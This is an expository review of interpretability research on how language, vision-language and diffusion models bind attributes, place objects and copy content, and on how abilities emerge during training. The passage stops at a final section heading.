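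The models also use the share of masked words. Catruna and Radoi copied only the component of the activations that represents this share from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one. The model's prediction became less certain, on average by about 40 per cent of the difference in certainty between the two texts, with a range of 13 to 88 per cent across models. A change of equal size in a random direction had little effect.

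The network's estimate of the share of masked words is therefore a good example of an emergent mechanism. Nobody labelled that share, no single position in the input contains it, and changing the estimate has the expected effect. The example also suggests that some differences between text and image generators result from what engineers choose to supply, since both use the noise level but only the text generator has to work it out.

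### Converting an autoregressive model to diffusion

Larger diffusion language models often start from the weights of an autoregressive model, so researchers can see which circuits survive the change. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA, on four tasks. Two of the tasks, working out which of two people received something and naming a year later than a given one, require only the preceding text. The other two, combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown) and filling in a missing phrase, depend on the whole sequence.

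For each model and task, Kong and colleagues estimated how much every connection between components affected the answer, and kept the top 1,000. They report the overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number of distinct ones. The table gives this as the approximate number shared out of 1,000. It also lists the average layer of the important components, weighted by influence, before and after conversion.

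| Task | Shared, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Shared, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves circuits for tasks that depend on the preceding text and reorganises the others. The changes in depth support this better than the overlap in connections does. In both pairs, the computation for the two whole-sequence tasks moved about ten layers earlier. But Qwen and Dream share more connections for the missing phrase than for the recipient's name, though the conclusion would suggest fewer.

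The shared connections matter for the recipient's name. Removing them reduced accuracy to 28.1 per cent, while removing an equal number of random unshared connections left it at 92.4 per cent. The shared connections may have had the largest effects to begin with, so a comparison with equally influential unshared connections would be stronger. For Countdown, removing the early-layer structures lowered accuracy much more than removing random or late-layer ones. This comparison covers only problems that both models solved, about a fifth of the total for Countdown. The conversion also changed both the training data and the objective, so the shift in depth cannot be attributed to the objective alone.

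### Separating the objective from the kind of data

These studies all concern language, so the kind of data can't explain the differences between their models. Changing from autoregressive generation to diffusion was enough to produce sinks that move between steps and do little harm when removed. Diffusion transformers for images show roughly the same behaviour. The contrast between language models and image generators therefore more likely comes from the method of generation than from the kind of data. Diffusion models differ from autoregressive ones both in their objective and in having no causal mask. A fixed first token is a natural default only with a causal mask, so the mask may account for much of the difference.

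Copying depends less on the method of generation. Both objectives led to a two-layer circuit that forms abruptly, though the circuit changed where the conditions required it. DLM-Scope's sparse features also looked much the same in diffusion and autoregressive language models.

No clear example of a copying head in an image generator appears to have been published, perhaps only because few people have looked. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025) noted that researchers had not systematically studied generators of continuous images with the kind of circuit analysis that revealed induction heads. The heads that carry object identity from the prompt to the picture move information between positions, but they don't search for a repeated pattern and copy what belongs next to it.

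Image diffusion models may not use the same circuit to copy repeated content, such as a row of identical windows, because they have no mask token. Each position holds a noisy version of its own content, so the network can partly match positions directly, without relying on their neighbours. Catruna and Radoi expect that even language models trained with random word replacements instead of masks may not learn the same circuit.

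Some image generators divide pictures into discrete tokens and predict these one at a time or from a partly masked picture. Each shares its objective with one of the two kinds of language model, so these generators would allow a direct test. A researcher could repeat a random block of image tokens, hide one token in the second copy, and measure how much the repetition helps the network predict it. If heads like those in language models were responsible, the objective would be enough to explain copying in both. If the network succeeded in some other way, or failed, the kind of data would matter.

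## Circuits that bind attributes and place objects

Copying only requires a match between two occurrences of a word. When a text or a picture contains several objects, a network also has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which object. "A red square and a blue circle" mentions the same four properties as "a blue square and a red circle". If a network represented each scene simply as a sum of features, both would give

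red + square + blue + circle

and no later layer could tell them apart. Psychologists call this the binding problem, and AI researchers have taken over the name.

When a prompt describes a red square among other objects, a language model has to bind red to the square to say what colour it is, and an image generator has to do the same to paint it red. Unlike the location of the Space Needle, this pairing can't come from the weights, because it holds only for this prompt. The network must therefore represent it in its activations.

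### Order tags in language models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts which state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask where Bob lives. Their hypothesis was that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations for each name and each country. Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. The tags don't depend on the words, so the first pair in any text has the same one. For pair number k,

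activation at the name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the country = g(country) + c(k)

where b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this on LLaMA 30B, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 texts. They added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the tags but leave the countries unchanged. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

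| Tags swapped | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |
| On the countries, using random vectors | 98% | 100% |

The double swap is the most convincing result. Either swap alone nearly always reverses the answers, and both together restore them, which would not happen if the edits merely damaged the activations.

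Tags taken from one task also worked in another. With three pairs in the text, where guessing gives 33 per cent accuracy, tags from the same task gave 88 per cent. Tags from a task about fruit gave 80 per cent, those from one about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent, and those from short biographies, where each attribute is several words long, gave only 47 per cent. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every large enough model of the two families they tested, but they also describe a question-answering task in which the model links the attribute to the entity directly, without a tag.

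*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) illustrates retrieval by order with boxes of fruit. In the example, a model is told that box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries, and is then asked for the colour of the fruit in box B.

1. While processing the text, the model tags box A and the apple as first, box B and the banana as second, and box C and the cherries as third.
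2. At the question, "box B" matches its earlier mention, and the tag "second" moves to the final position.
3. The final position attends to the fruit tagged "second" and retrieves the information that leads to "yellow", a colour the text never mentions.

If a researcher swapped the tags of the banana and the cherries after step 1, the model should answer "red".

An experiment on Llama 3 70B shows that the tag and the content arrive separately. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink without seeing what the other does. In one story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, so the correct answer to a question about Carla's drink is "coffee". In the other, Carla's tea comes first. They ran the model on both stories with the same question and copied the activation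 at the final position from the second run into the first.

If that activation already contained the drink, the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the tag "first", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying the activation at any layer from 34 to 52 gave "beer", while copying it after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore retrieves the drink between layers 52 and 56.

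Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model copies the same tag to two places, the drink and later the end of the question, and attention connects the two copies. An induction head, by contrast, passes information about a word only to the position right after it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that lookbacks develop because a language model processes a story before it reaches the question. Tags let it store facts in a form that suits many possible questions.

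Tags based on order work most easily in stories with only two drinks. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that retrieval by order works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes imprecise in the middle. With twenty boxes, a signal for "roughly the tenth" does not identify a single box. Across ten tasks, nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters combined order with two more precise signals. One matches the content of the queried item, such as the words "box B", and the other points directly to the answer.

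### Locations as tags in vision-language models

Objects in a picture have locations rather than an order of mention. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B uses location to tag each object. They gave the model a picture of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, then asked it to describe the shape the caption left out.

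Suppose a picture shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption already mentions the red square, so the correct continuation is "blue". Assouel and colleagues ran the model on a second picture with the two objects swapped, and copied the output of one attention head at the final position from that run into the original one. The unmentioned object is on the left in the second picture, so a head that carries its location should make the model retrieve the colour of the object on the left in the original picture and answer "red". The heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21. In a similar test, the second picture had a different object in place of the blue circle, and the heads that transferred the new object's colour were mainly in layers 21 to 27. The model thus computes the object's location and then retrieves what is there.

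Assouel and colleagues also swapped the tags themselves, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done. They calculated the average difference between the keys for two locations, added it to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model name the other object's colour with an efficacy of 93 to 99 per cent. The same swap had far less effect in earlier layers.

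Vision-language models make more binding errors when objects share features. For example, a three-by-three grid might have only three colours and three shapes, with each colour appearing three times. The tags were weaker in such pictures. To test whether weak tags cause the errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced the activation at the final position in layer 18 with its average over pictures in which every object was distinct and the missing object was in the same place.

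| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, with replaced activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement closed about half of the gap. But the researchers chose the average that matched the correct answer, which gave the model the location of the missing object. The result shows that a clear location signal would prevent many errors. Assouel and colleagues do not explain why the signal is weak.

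### Two sources of location

The location tags could come from the model's image encoder or from its language model. Cui and colleagues tried to separate the two sources in five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. Their basic pictures showed three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model had to name the colour of the square on a given side of another.

A linear probe trained on the image encoder's output predicted whether a square was first, second or third with almost perfect accuracy on new pictures. When applied to the empty background, the same probe gave each square's position throughout a strip of the picture around that square, so a row of three squares produced three vertical strips.

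Cui and colleagues tested whether the model uses the strips by swapping the activations for the left and right sides of the picture, using a second picture chosen so that the colours stayed where they were. Swapping only the positions covered by the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the squares together with their strips made the model name the colour on the wrong side. The model therefore relies on location information in the background.

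The apparent conflict with the key swaps, which affected only the objects and worked nearly every time, may come from a difference between the edits. Assouel and colleagues changed the keys across all the layers where the model retrieves features, while Cui and colleagues replaced activations at one layer and left the strips intact. The unchanged background could then have restored the original order in later layers.

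Next, Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's location information by replacing each square's encoding with that of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's encoding with that of an empty picture. Accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. In this condition, swapping only the squares did reverse the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The language model can therefore compute the order itself and attach it to the objects, much as it does with words, but it normally relies mainly on the encoder.

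### How a diffusion transformer places two objects

An image generator has the opposite task, because the objects its prompt describes do not exist yet. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators from scratch to study how they put objects in the right place. The training set had 10,000 pictures, each showing two shapes on a grey background, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". It used three kinds of shape, two colours and eight directions, with several wordings for each direction. Captions often omitted the colours.

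The clearest circuit appeared in generators without a pretrained text encoder. Wang and colleagues gave each word a fixed random vector and added a signal for its place in the sentence. Nothing in the encoded prompt then related "above" to "higher than", or connected either with the word "square". The generator had to learn all of this itself. In the largest version, with 12 layers of 12 heads, it worked as follows:

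1. At the first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise, a cross-attention head in layer 2 (L2H8) compares every image position with the relation word. For "above", the match is strongest at the top of the picture and weakens smoothly towards the bottom.
2. The head's output marks the image positions according to this gradient, which shows where the first object in the caption belongs.
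3. A few steps later, a head in layer 4 (L4H3) makes the marked positions attend to the word for that object's shape, such as "square".
4. This head adds the features of a square at those positions, and denoising turns them into a visible square.

The gradient can form before there is any picture because the architecture adds a fixed location signal to each image position. L2H8 has learned queries and keys that align these signals with relation words. Diagonal relations combine two gradients. Wang and colleagues found that the attention map for "below and right" was the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". Suppose "below" gives the rows of a three-by-three grid scores of 0, 1 and 2 from top to bottom, and "right" gives the columns the same scores from left to right. The sum is then 4 in the bottom right corner, 2 in the centre and 0 in the top left corner.

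Removing L2H8's attention to the relation word reduced the share of pictures with the right relation from 67 to 33 per cent. Removing L4H3's attention to the objects' words reduced the share with the right shapes from 90 to 76 per cent. Other heads had little effect in either test. The modest drop in shape accuracy suggests that the network has routes for shape information besides L4H3.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether L4H3 uses the marks. They gave it artificial image positions containing only the location signal and L2H8's output. The marked positions attended to "square", but no clear pattern appeared without L2H8's output. The relation head also appeared in two smaller versions of the generator, but not in the smallest, which rarely placed the objects correctly.

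The captions named each relation, but nobody specified a gradient or a division of labour between two heads. The evidence is better for placing objects than for binding colours to them. In Wang and colleagues' stated procedure for making the pictures, the first shape in the caption is always red and the second always blue, so a network can learn the colours from word order alone. The generator needed the word-order signal to distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square". Without that signal, it bound shapes and colours correctly in 42 per cent of pictures and got the relation right in 21 per cent.

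In all three kinds of network, a tag is in place before the content arrives.

| | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Small diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recall a drink from a story | Describe an object in a picture | Draw two objects |
| Tag | First or second in the story | Location in the picture | Region where an object belongs |
| Layers with the tag | 34–52 | 18–21 | 2 |
| Layers that fetch the content | 52–56 | 21–27 | 4 |

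The two mechanisms resemble each other in their order of operations, but their tags have different origins. The diffusion transformer builds its tags from location signals that engineers supplied. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the reason for lookbacks is the need to prepare for unknown questions, which the diffusion transformer doesn't have because it receives the whole prompt at the start.

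### What changes with the text encoder

Wang and colleagues trained the same generator on the same pictures with the pretrained T5 encoder and found a different circuit. Blocking attention to the relation word now made little difference, but blocking attention to the second shape word ("circle" in the example above) lowered the scores for shape, binding and relation by 50 per cent. T5 mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, so the vector for "circle" already contains the relation.

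They confirmed this by editing that vector. They took the vector for "square" in the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", subtracted the average contribution of "lower left" and added three times that of "lower right". The circle moved to the other side, and the shapes and colours stayed the same. A head in layer 3 produces a gradient much like L2H8's, but from the second shape word instead of the relation word.

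The two generators were about equally accurate on captions worded as in training, but their accuracy differed on slightly different captions. The table gives the share of pictures with the right relation, and includes a third generator with a CLIP encoder.

| Caption | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| "The" added before the second object | 86% | 50% | 78% |
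| "The" added before both objects | 83% | 53% | 79% |

Adding "the" shifts T5's vector for the second shape in a direction that the generator treats as "lower left", and the objects moved that way. Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to a circuit that takes both the object and the relation from a single word. But the CLIP generator also depends mainly on the second shape word, and removing two heads from a smaller version brought the relation score down towards chance, yet the CLIP generator tolerated the extra words. The fragility therefore probably comes more from how T5's vectors change with the wording than from the circuit itself.

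The comparison also suggests that whether a mechanism belongs to the image generator depends on how the text is encoded. A generator given random vectors learns to interpret relation words itself, whereas one given T5 or CLIP embeddings learns to extract the relation, which the encoder has already combined with the object.

### Training on images changes how a model binds words

Training on images can also change how a network handles text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on a retrieval task. A typical text lists a red circle and a green triangle, then labels the circle item A and the triangle item B. The model has to identify which item is red. It learned to do this perfectly for lists of up to eight objects, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 per cent on longer lists.

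The researchers then replaced the list of objects with pictures, encoded by a separate pretrained network, and continued training. Finally, they trained the model on a mixture of 80 per cent text and 20 per cent pictures. The training examples still never contained more than eight objects, but the model's accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 per cent.

Images take up many more positions in the input than short lists do, so the model might have improved only because it had trained on longer inputs. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens between the pairs in the text. The model could not attend to these tokens, but they spread the pairs over a wider range of positions.

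| Training | Accuracy on longer lists of text |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% |
| Text with inserted tokens | 57.5% |
| Text and images | 69.5% |
| Text and images, with inserted tokens | 83.6% |

The range of positions explains only part of the gain. Extra training time is a less likely explanation, because the original training on text had continued until performance stopped improving.

Buzeta and colleagues found that the models used different circuits. The model trained only on text used position to bind attributes. In the example, it located "red" in the first pair, separately located "circle" in the first pair, and selected the item whose position matched. It never represented "red circle" as a unit. With more than eight pairs, it needed positions that had never occurred in training.

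The models trained on images explicitly copied "red" into the activations for "circle" in the list. In one version of the circuit, the later mention of "circle" next to item A then retrieved "red", which the model could match directly to the question. In another, the model used "red" in the question to retrieve "circle", then used "circle" to find the item. Which version developed depended on the image encoder and the random starting weights. Probes confirmed the difference between the models, since the colour was easy to decode at the shape's position only after training on images.

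The researchers suggest that pictures discourage binding by position because an object's place in a picture had no bearing on the answer. The model had to match objects by content, and it kept doing so when it was given text again. This is consistent with the location tags in Qwen2-VL, since location works well for picking out an object within one picture but doesn't help match that object with an item in a separate list.

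Combining an attribute and an object in one vector made this model more robust, but relying on such a vector made the diffusion transformer with T5 fragile. Neither way of binding is more robust in general, and the two models were tested differently. Longer lists disrupt counting but leave the combined vectors intact, whereas adding "the" changes T5's combined vector itself.

### Tests on larger models and natural images

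Most of these experiments used a handful of shapes, names or drinks, and many included only cases the model had answered correctly. For vision-language models, the best evidence that the results extend beyond such cases comes from photographs. Cui and colleagues took the directions their probes had learned for "first", "second" and "third", and added them to the activations at every image position while the model judged whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. This raised accuracy from 60 to 82 per cent for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53 to 72 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Adding random directions raised accuracy only to 65 and 57 per cent, respectively.

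Cui and colleagues chose the strength of the edit separately for each photograph, which inflates these figures, but they report that the gains persist when the strength is chosen using other photographs. It is less clear that the edit works by strengthening order. Directions learned from horizontal rows corrected 33 per cent of the errors about above and below, while those learned from vertical columns corrected 35 per cent. They interpret this as a shared code for order, but the edit might instead make the model rely more on the picture's layout in general.

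Image training also affects how large models handle text, though the effect is smaller. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B was 76.0 per cent accurate, compared with 62.6 per cent for the language model it was built from. In three generations of Qwen, Buzeta and colleagues found that the ratio of binding by content to binding by position was higher in the vision-language version, by 0.12, 0.06 and 0.64. But the ratio was already between 1.2 and 1.8 in the versions without images, so these models bind more by content than by position even before they are trained on images. The small text-only transformer, which relied almost entirely on position, is therefore a poor model of them. The vision-language versions may also differ from the originals in ways other than image training, such as training on additional text.

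The evidence is weakest for image generation. Wang and colleagues applied their methods to PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator, and found that it had some success placing objects for only 8 of 30 pairs. They then blocked attention to individual words in its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found that most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns. The small generator with T5, by contrast, had hardly used the relation word. They also searched the weights and found three heads that could turn a relation into a gradient over the image. This does not establish that the generator's pictures depend on those heads. Ablating them, as Wang and colleagues did with L2H8, would test whether they do.

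## Networks observed during training on synthetic data

The small generator that learned to place two shapes trained only on synthetic pictures made to a specification. With synthetic data, unlike photographs or web text, researchers know every property that varies, decide which combinations the network sees, and can change how often each one occurs. Small networks also take little compute to train, so researchers can save copies, called checkpoints, at many stages of training and see when an ability appears and what changes inside the network at that time.

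The timing bears on a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The size required depended on the model family. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters and LaMDA needed 68 billion. On a test of word meaning in context, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes, but PaLM did better than chance at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

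In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right. The share of correct answers is then p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For ten-token answers:

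| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the share of correct answers rises more than fivefold. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions and so appear to lack the ability altogether.

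Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, and the jumps in performance became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance on exact answers. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced a jump in image networks that compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off rose abruptly.

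Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scores can hide gradual progress. They did not think this was the whole explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it rates the right option as the most probable. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA by the probability it gave to the right option, its jumps disappeared as well.

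Some abilities have a threshold under any metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps while others persist, for example when training runs with different random seeds fall into two separate groups.

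Whichever side is right about the scores, a mechanism inside the network could form abruptly while a score rises smoothly, or the reverse.

### Combining shape, size and colour

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on 5,000 pictures of single objects. Each object was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight classes. Instead of a written prompt, the models received three numbers specifying these properties, so no text encoder could have supplied the concepts. They trained on only four classes: the large red circle and the three classes that differ from it in one property. Of the remaining four, three were one property away from the nearest training class, and the small blue triangle was two away.

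The researchers used separate classifiers to judge the shape, colour and size of the generated pictures. By the fourth epoch (pass through the training data), the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it strongly favoured red, the most common colour in training, up to the tenth. It began to draw blue objects in the classes one step away around epoch 20. It started drawing small blue triangles only around epoch 40, and then improved quickly.

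Okawa and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to multiplication, because their score is the product of the probabilities that shape, colour and size are right. If these are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.16 and the average is 0.67. If the probability for colour then rises to 0.9, the product increases by 0.57, to 0.73, while the average increases by only 0.23, to 0.9.

They illustrate the idea with a simple model of learning. If each of n skills has a probability p of being learned at each step, independently and permanently, the probability that all n are in place after t steps is

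P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, one skill is more likely than not to be in place after 14 steps, two after 24, four after 36 and eight after 49. Combinations of more skills therefore appear later, but doubling the number of skills adds only 10 to 13 steps each time.

This is nearly the same arithmetic as in the dispute over language models. Schaeffer and colleagues argue there that the product makes smooth progress look abrupt, whereas Okawa and colleagues consider the average misleading, because a small red triangle is a failure when the request was for a blue one. But multiplication can't be the only cause of the late jump, since the score for colour alone also stayed low until late in training. The classifiers show that colour was the bottleneck, but not what changed in the network when it learned to vary colour.

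The skills also needed different amounts of data. The model began to change colour after about ten pictures of large blue circles, but it needed more pictures of large red triangles before it made any progress on shape. When the training classes were further apart, the model drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and fine-tuning on the missing classes did not correct this. On photographs of celebrities, described by gender, smile and hair colour, combinations mostly appeared in the expected order, with one exception that the researchers attribute to an excess of women in the data.

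More recent work supports the emphasis on combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) varied the share of possible combinations in the training data and the number of pictures of each. Increasing that share helped the model with unseen combinations more than adding pictures did.

### An ability that appears before prompts elicit it

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) asked whether a diffusion model that draws the wrong picture might already be able to draw the right one. They trained a model on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested it on small blue circles.

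At each checkpoint, they plotted the accuracy of colour against the accuracy of size in the generated pictures, a plane they call concept space. The model's path across it depended on what they call the concept signal:

σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

Here z lists the concepts, G turns them into a picture, and σᵢ, the signal for concept i, measures how much the picture changes when that concept changes. The researchers strengthened the colour signal by increasing the contrast between red and blue, and the size signal by increasing the size difference between large and small objects. The model learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger. When size had the stronger signal, the model at first responded to requests for small blue circles by producing small red ones. The path of its outputs as it learned headed towards that training class, then later turned sharply towards small blue circles.

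Park and colleagues tested the model around this turn in three ways:

1. They gave it the ordinary prompt.
2. They added or subtracted the component for a concept, such as blue, in the vector that represents the prompt inside the network.
3. They exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

Both interventions worked from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. The ordinary prompt worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. Neither intervention worked at checkpoints before the turn, which suggests that they don't simply force blue into the picture.

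The researchers also moved the prompt-processing module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, checkpoints with the transplanted module produced the right picture from about the same point in training as the interventions did. So the rest of the network could already draw small blue circles by then, and later training mainly taught the prompt module to trigger this ability. This experiment locates the delay in one module but does not identify the units or heads that vary size and colour independently.

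When trained on photographs labelled by gender and hat, the model could draw women with hats from around 500,000 steps with interventions, but it still had not learned to do so from ordinary prompts by two million steps.

Incomplete captions also delay learning. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some of the prompts for red triangles, just as real captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red. As they removed it more often, the triangles that the model drew when prompted for blue ones became purple and eventually red. When they removed half of the mentions, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts worked in every run after about 1,000 steps. A poor result from a prompt is therefore weak evidence that an image generator lacks an ability.

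### Percolation in an artificial language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) invented a language with two kinds of rule. A grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints fix which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. They trained a small GPT-style transformer to write sentences, unscramble sentences, and build sentences around given words. Every training step used new sentences, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data.

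The model learned the rules in stages:

- After about 100 steps, it wrote grammatical sentences.
- At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects go together rose from near zero to perfect. It improved suddenly at the other two tasks soon afterwards.
- After roughly 10,000 steps, it began to improve steadily at matching entities with descriptions, and eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent. Memorising the pairs in the training data would have given at most about 20 per cent, so it must have inferred some it had never seen.

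The training loss also dropped suddenly at about 1,000 steps, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues assume in their argument that this continuous metric falls smoothly. Lubana and colleagues add that a continuous metric can be a poor measure of progress. For example, if the right answer to a sum is 21, a digit-by-digit score treats 22 and 11 alike because each has one digit wrong by one, even though 22 is much closer.

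Lubana and colleagues explain how the model infers unseen pairs using percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into one large network. Here, a link connects an entity and a property whenever they occur together in the data. If "man" occurs with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" occurs only with "walk", a path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". The model can then infer that a lawyer may be stoic. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring", which occurs only with "telephone".

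With few lines, the graph consists of small separate clusters. For E entities and K properties joined at random, one cluster starts to take over when the share of possible pairs present exceeds

p_c ≈ 1 / √(EK)

which corresponds to about √(EK) pairs. Each class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 400 of 162,000 possible pairs, or 0.25 per cent.

The theory predicts that the number of steps before the model generalises grows with √K, where K is the number of properties, so quadrupling K should double the number of steps. Lubana and colleagues found this relation for the accuracy of descriptions. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, however, the number of steps grew with K^1.5, so quadrupling K would multiply it by eight. It grew even faster when they doubled the number of entities, and they have no explanation for either result.

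The match for descriptions supports the theory's account of how the timing changes, but not its account of when the transition happens. The researchers estimate that the model could have memorised up to about 15 per cent of the pairs before it began to generalise, which is far above the threshold. The graph describes the data, and the researchers do not identify a part of the network that follows its paths, so the percolating cluster has not yet been shown to be a mechanism that the model uses.

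### How words become linked to what they describe

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) follows internal parts of a network through training. It examines how the network learns to connect a word with the thing it refers to, which philosophers call symbol grounding. The main data were transcripts of real conversations with children, annotated with descriptions of the scene. The researchers controlled the vocabulary, giving each word one token for scene descriptions and an unrelated one for speech. The model therefore had to learn that the "book" someone is holding and the "book" someone mentions go together.

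To measure this, they compared the model's surprisal, −log P(word), when the scene contained the matching object and when it contained a different one. They averaged the difference, called the grounding information gain, over 100 nouns, each in ten contexts with 99 alternative objects.

During training, the gain grew in transformers and in Mamba-2, which processes text in sequence without attention, but hardly grew in LSTMs. At first, words that often occurred near their objects had the largest gains. That correlation later weakened while the gain kept growing, so the model had learned more than which tokens tend to occur together.

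Wu and colleagues searched a 12-layer transformer for what they call aggregate heads, attention heads that carry information from the object in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. They set these heads' outputs to zero and compared the resulting surprisal, which is higher when prediction is worse, with the surprisal after zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

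| Training steps | Average number of aggregate heads | Surprisal, unaltered | Random heads zeroed | Aggregate heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |

The number of heads and their importance increased together. Most of the heads were in layers 7 and 8. The researchers chose them partly by their estimated influence on the loss, so random heads are a lenient control. The gather heads, which collect information at the object's token, are a better comparison because the researchers chose them in a similar way. Zeroing the gather heads did not make prediction worse.

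Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs and dialogues about them. DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, turned each photograph into vectors for the language model. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over the object. The gain was smaller but again grew during training. After 300,000 steps, zeroing the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while zeroing random heads raised it to 8.11.

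At this model's 20,000-step checkpoint, about 32 heads already met the definition of an aggregate head, nearly as many as at the end of training. But zeroing them raised surprisal to 9.96, almost the same as zeroing random heads (9.95). The attention pattern was therefore in place before the model depended on these heads more than on others, so counting heads alone would date the mechanism too early.

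Wu and colleagues found many heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a full-size vision-language model, but did not remove them. The model's image encoder had also learned from captions, so some of the link between words and objects may come from the encoder.

### Scores, latent abilities and components

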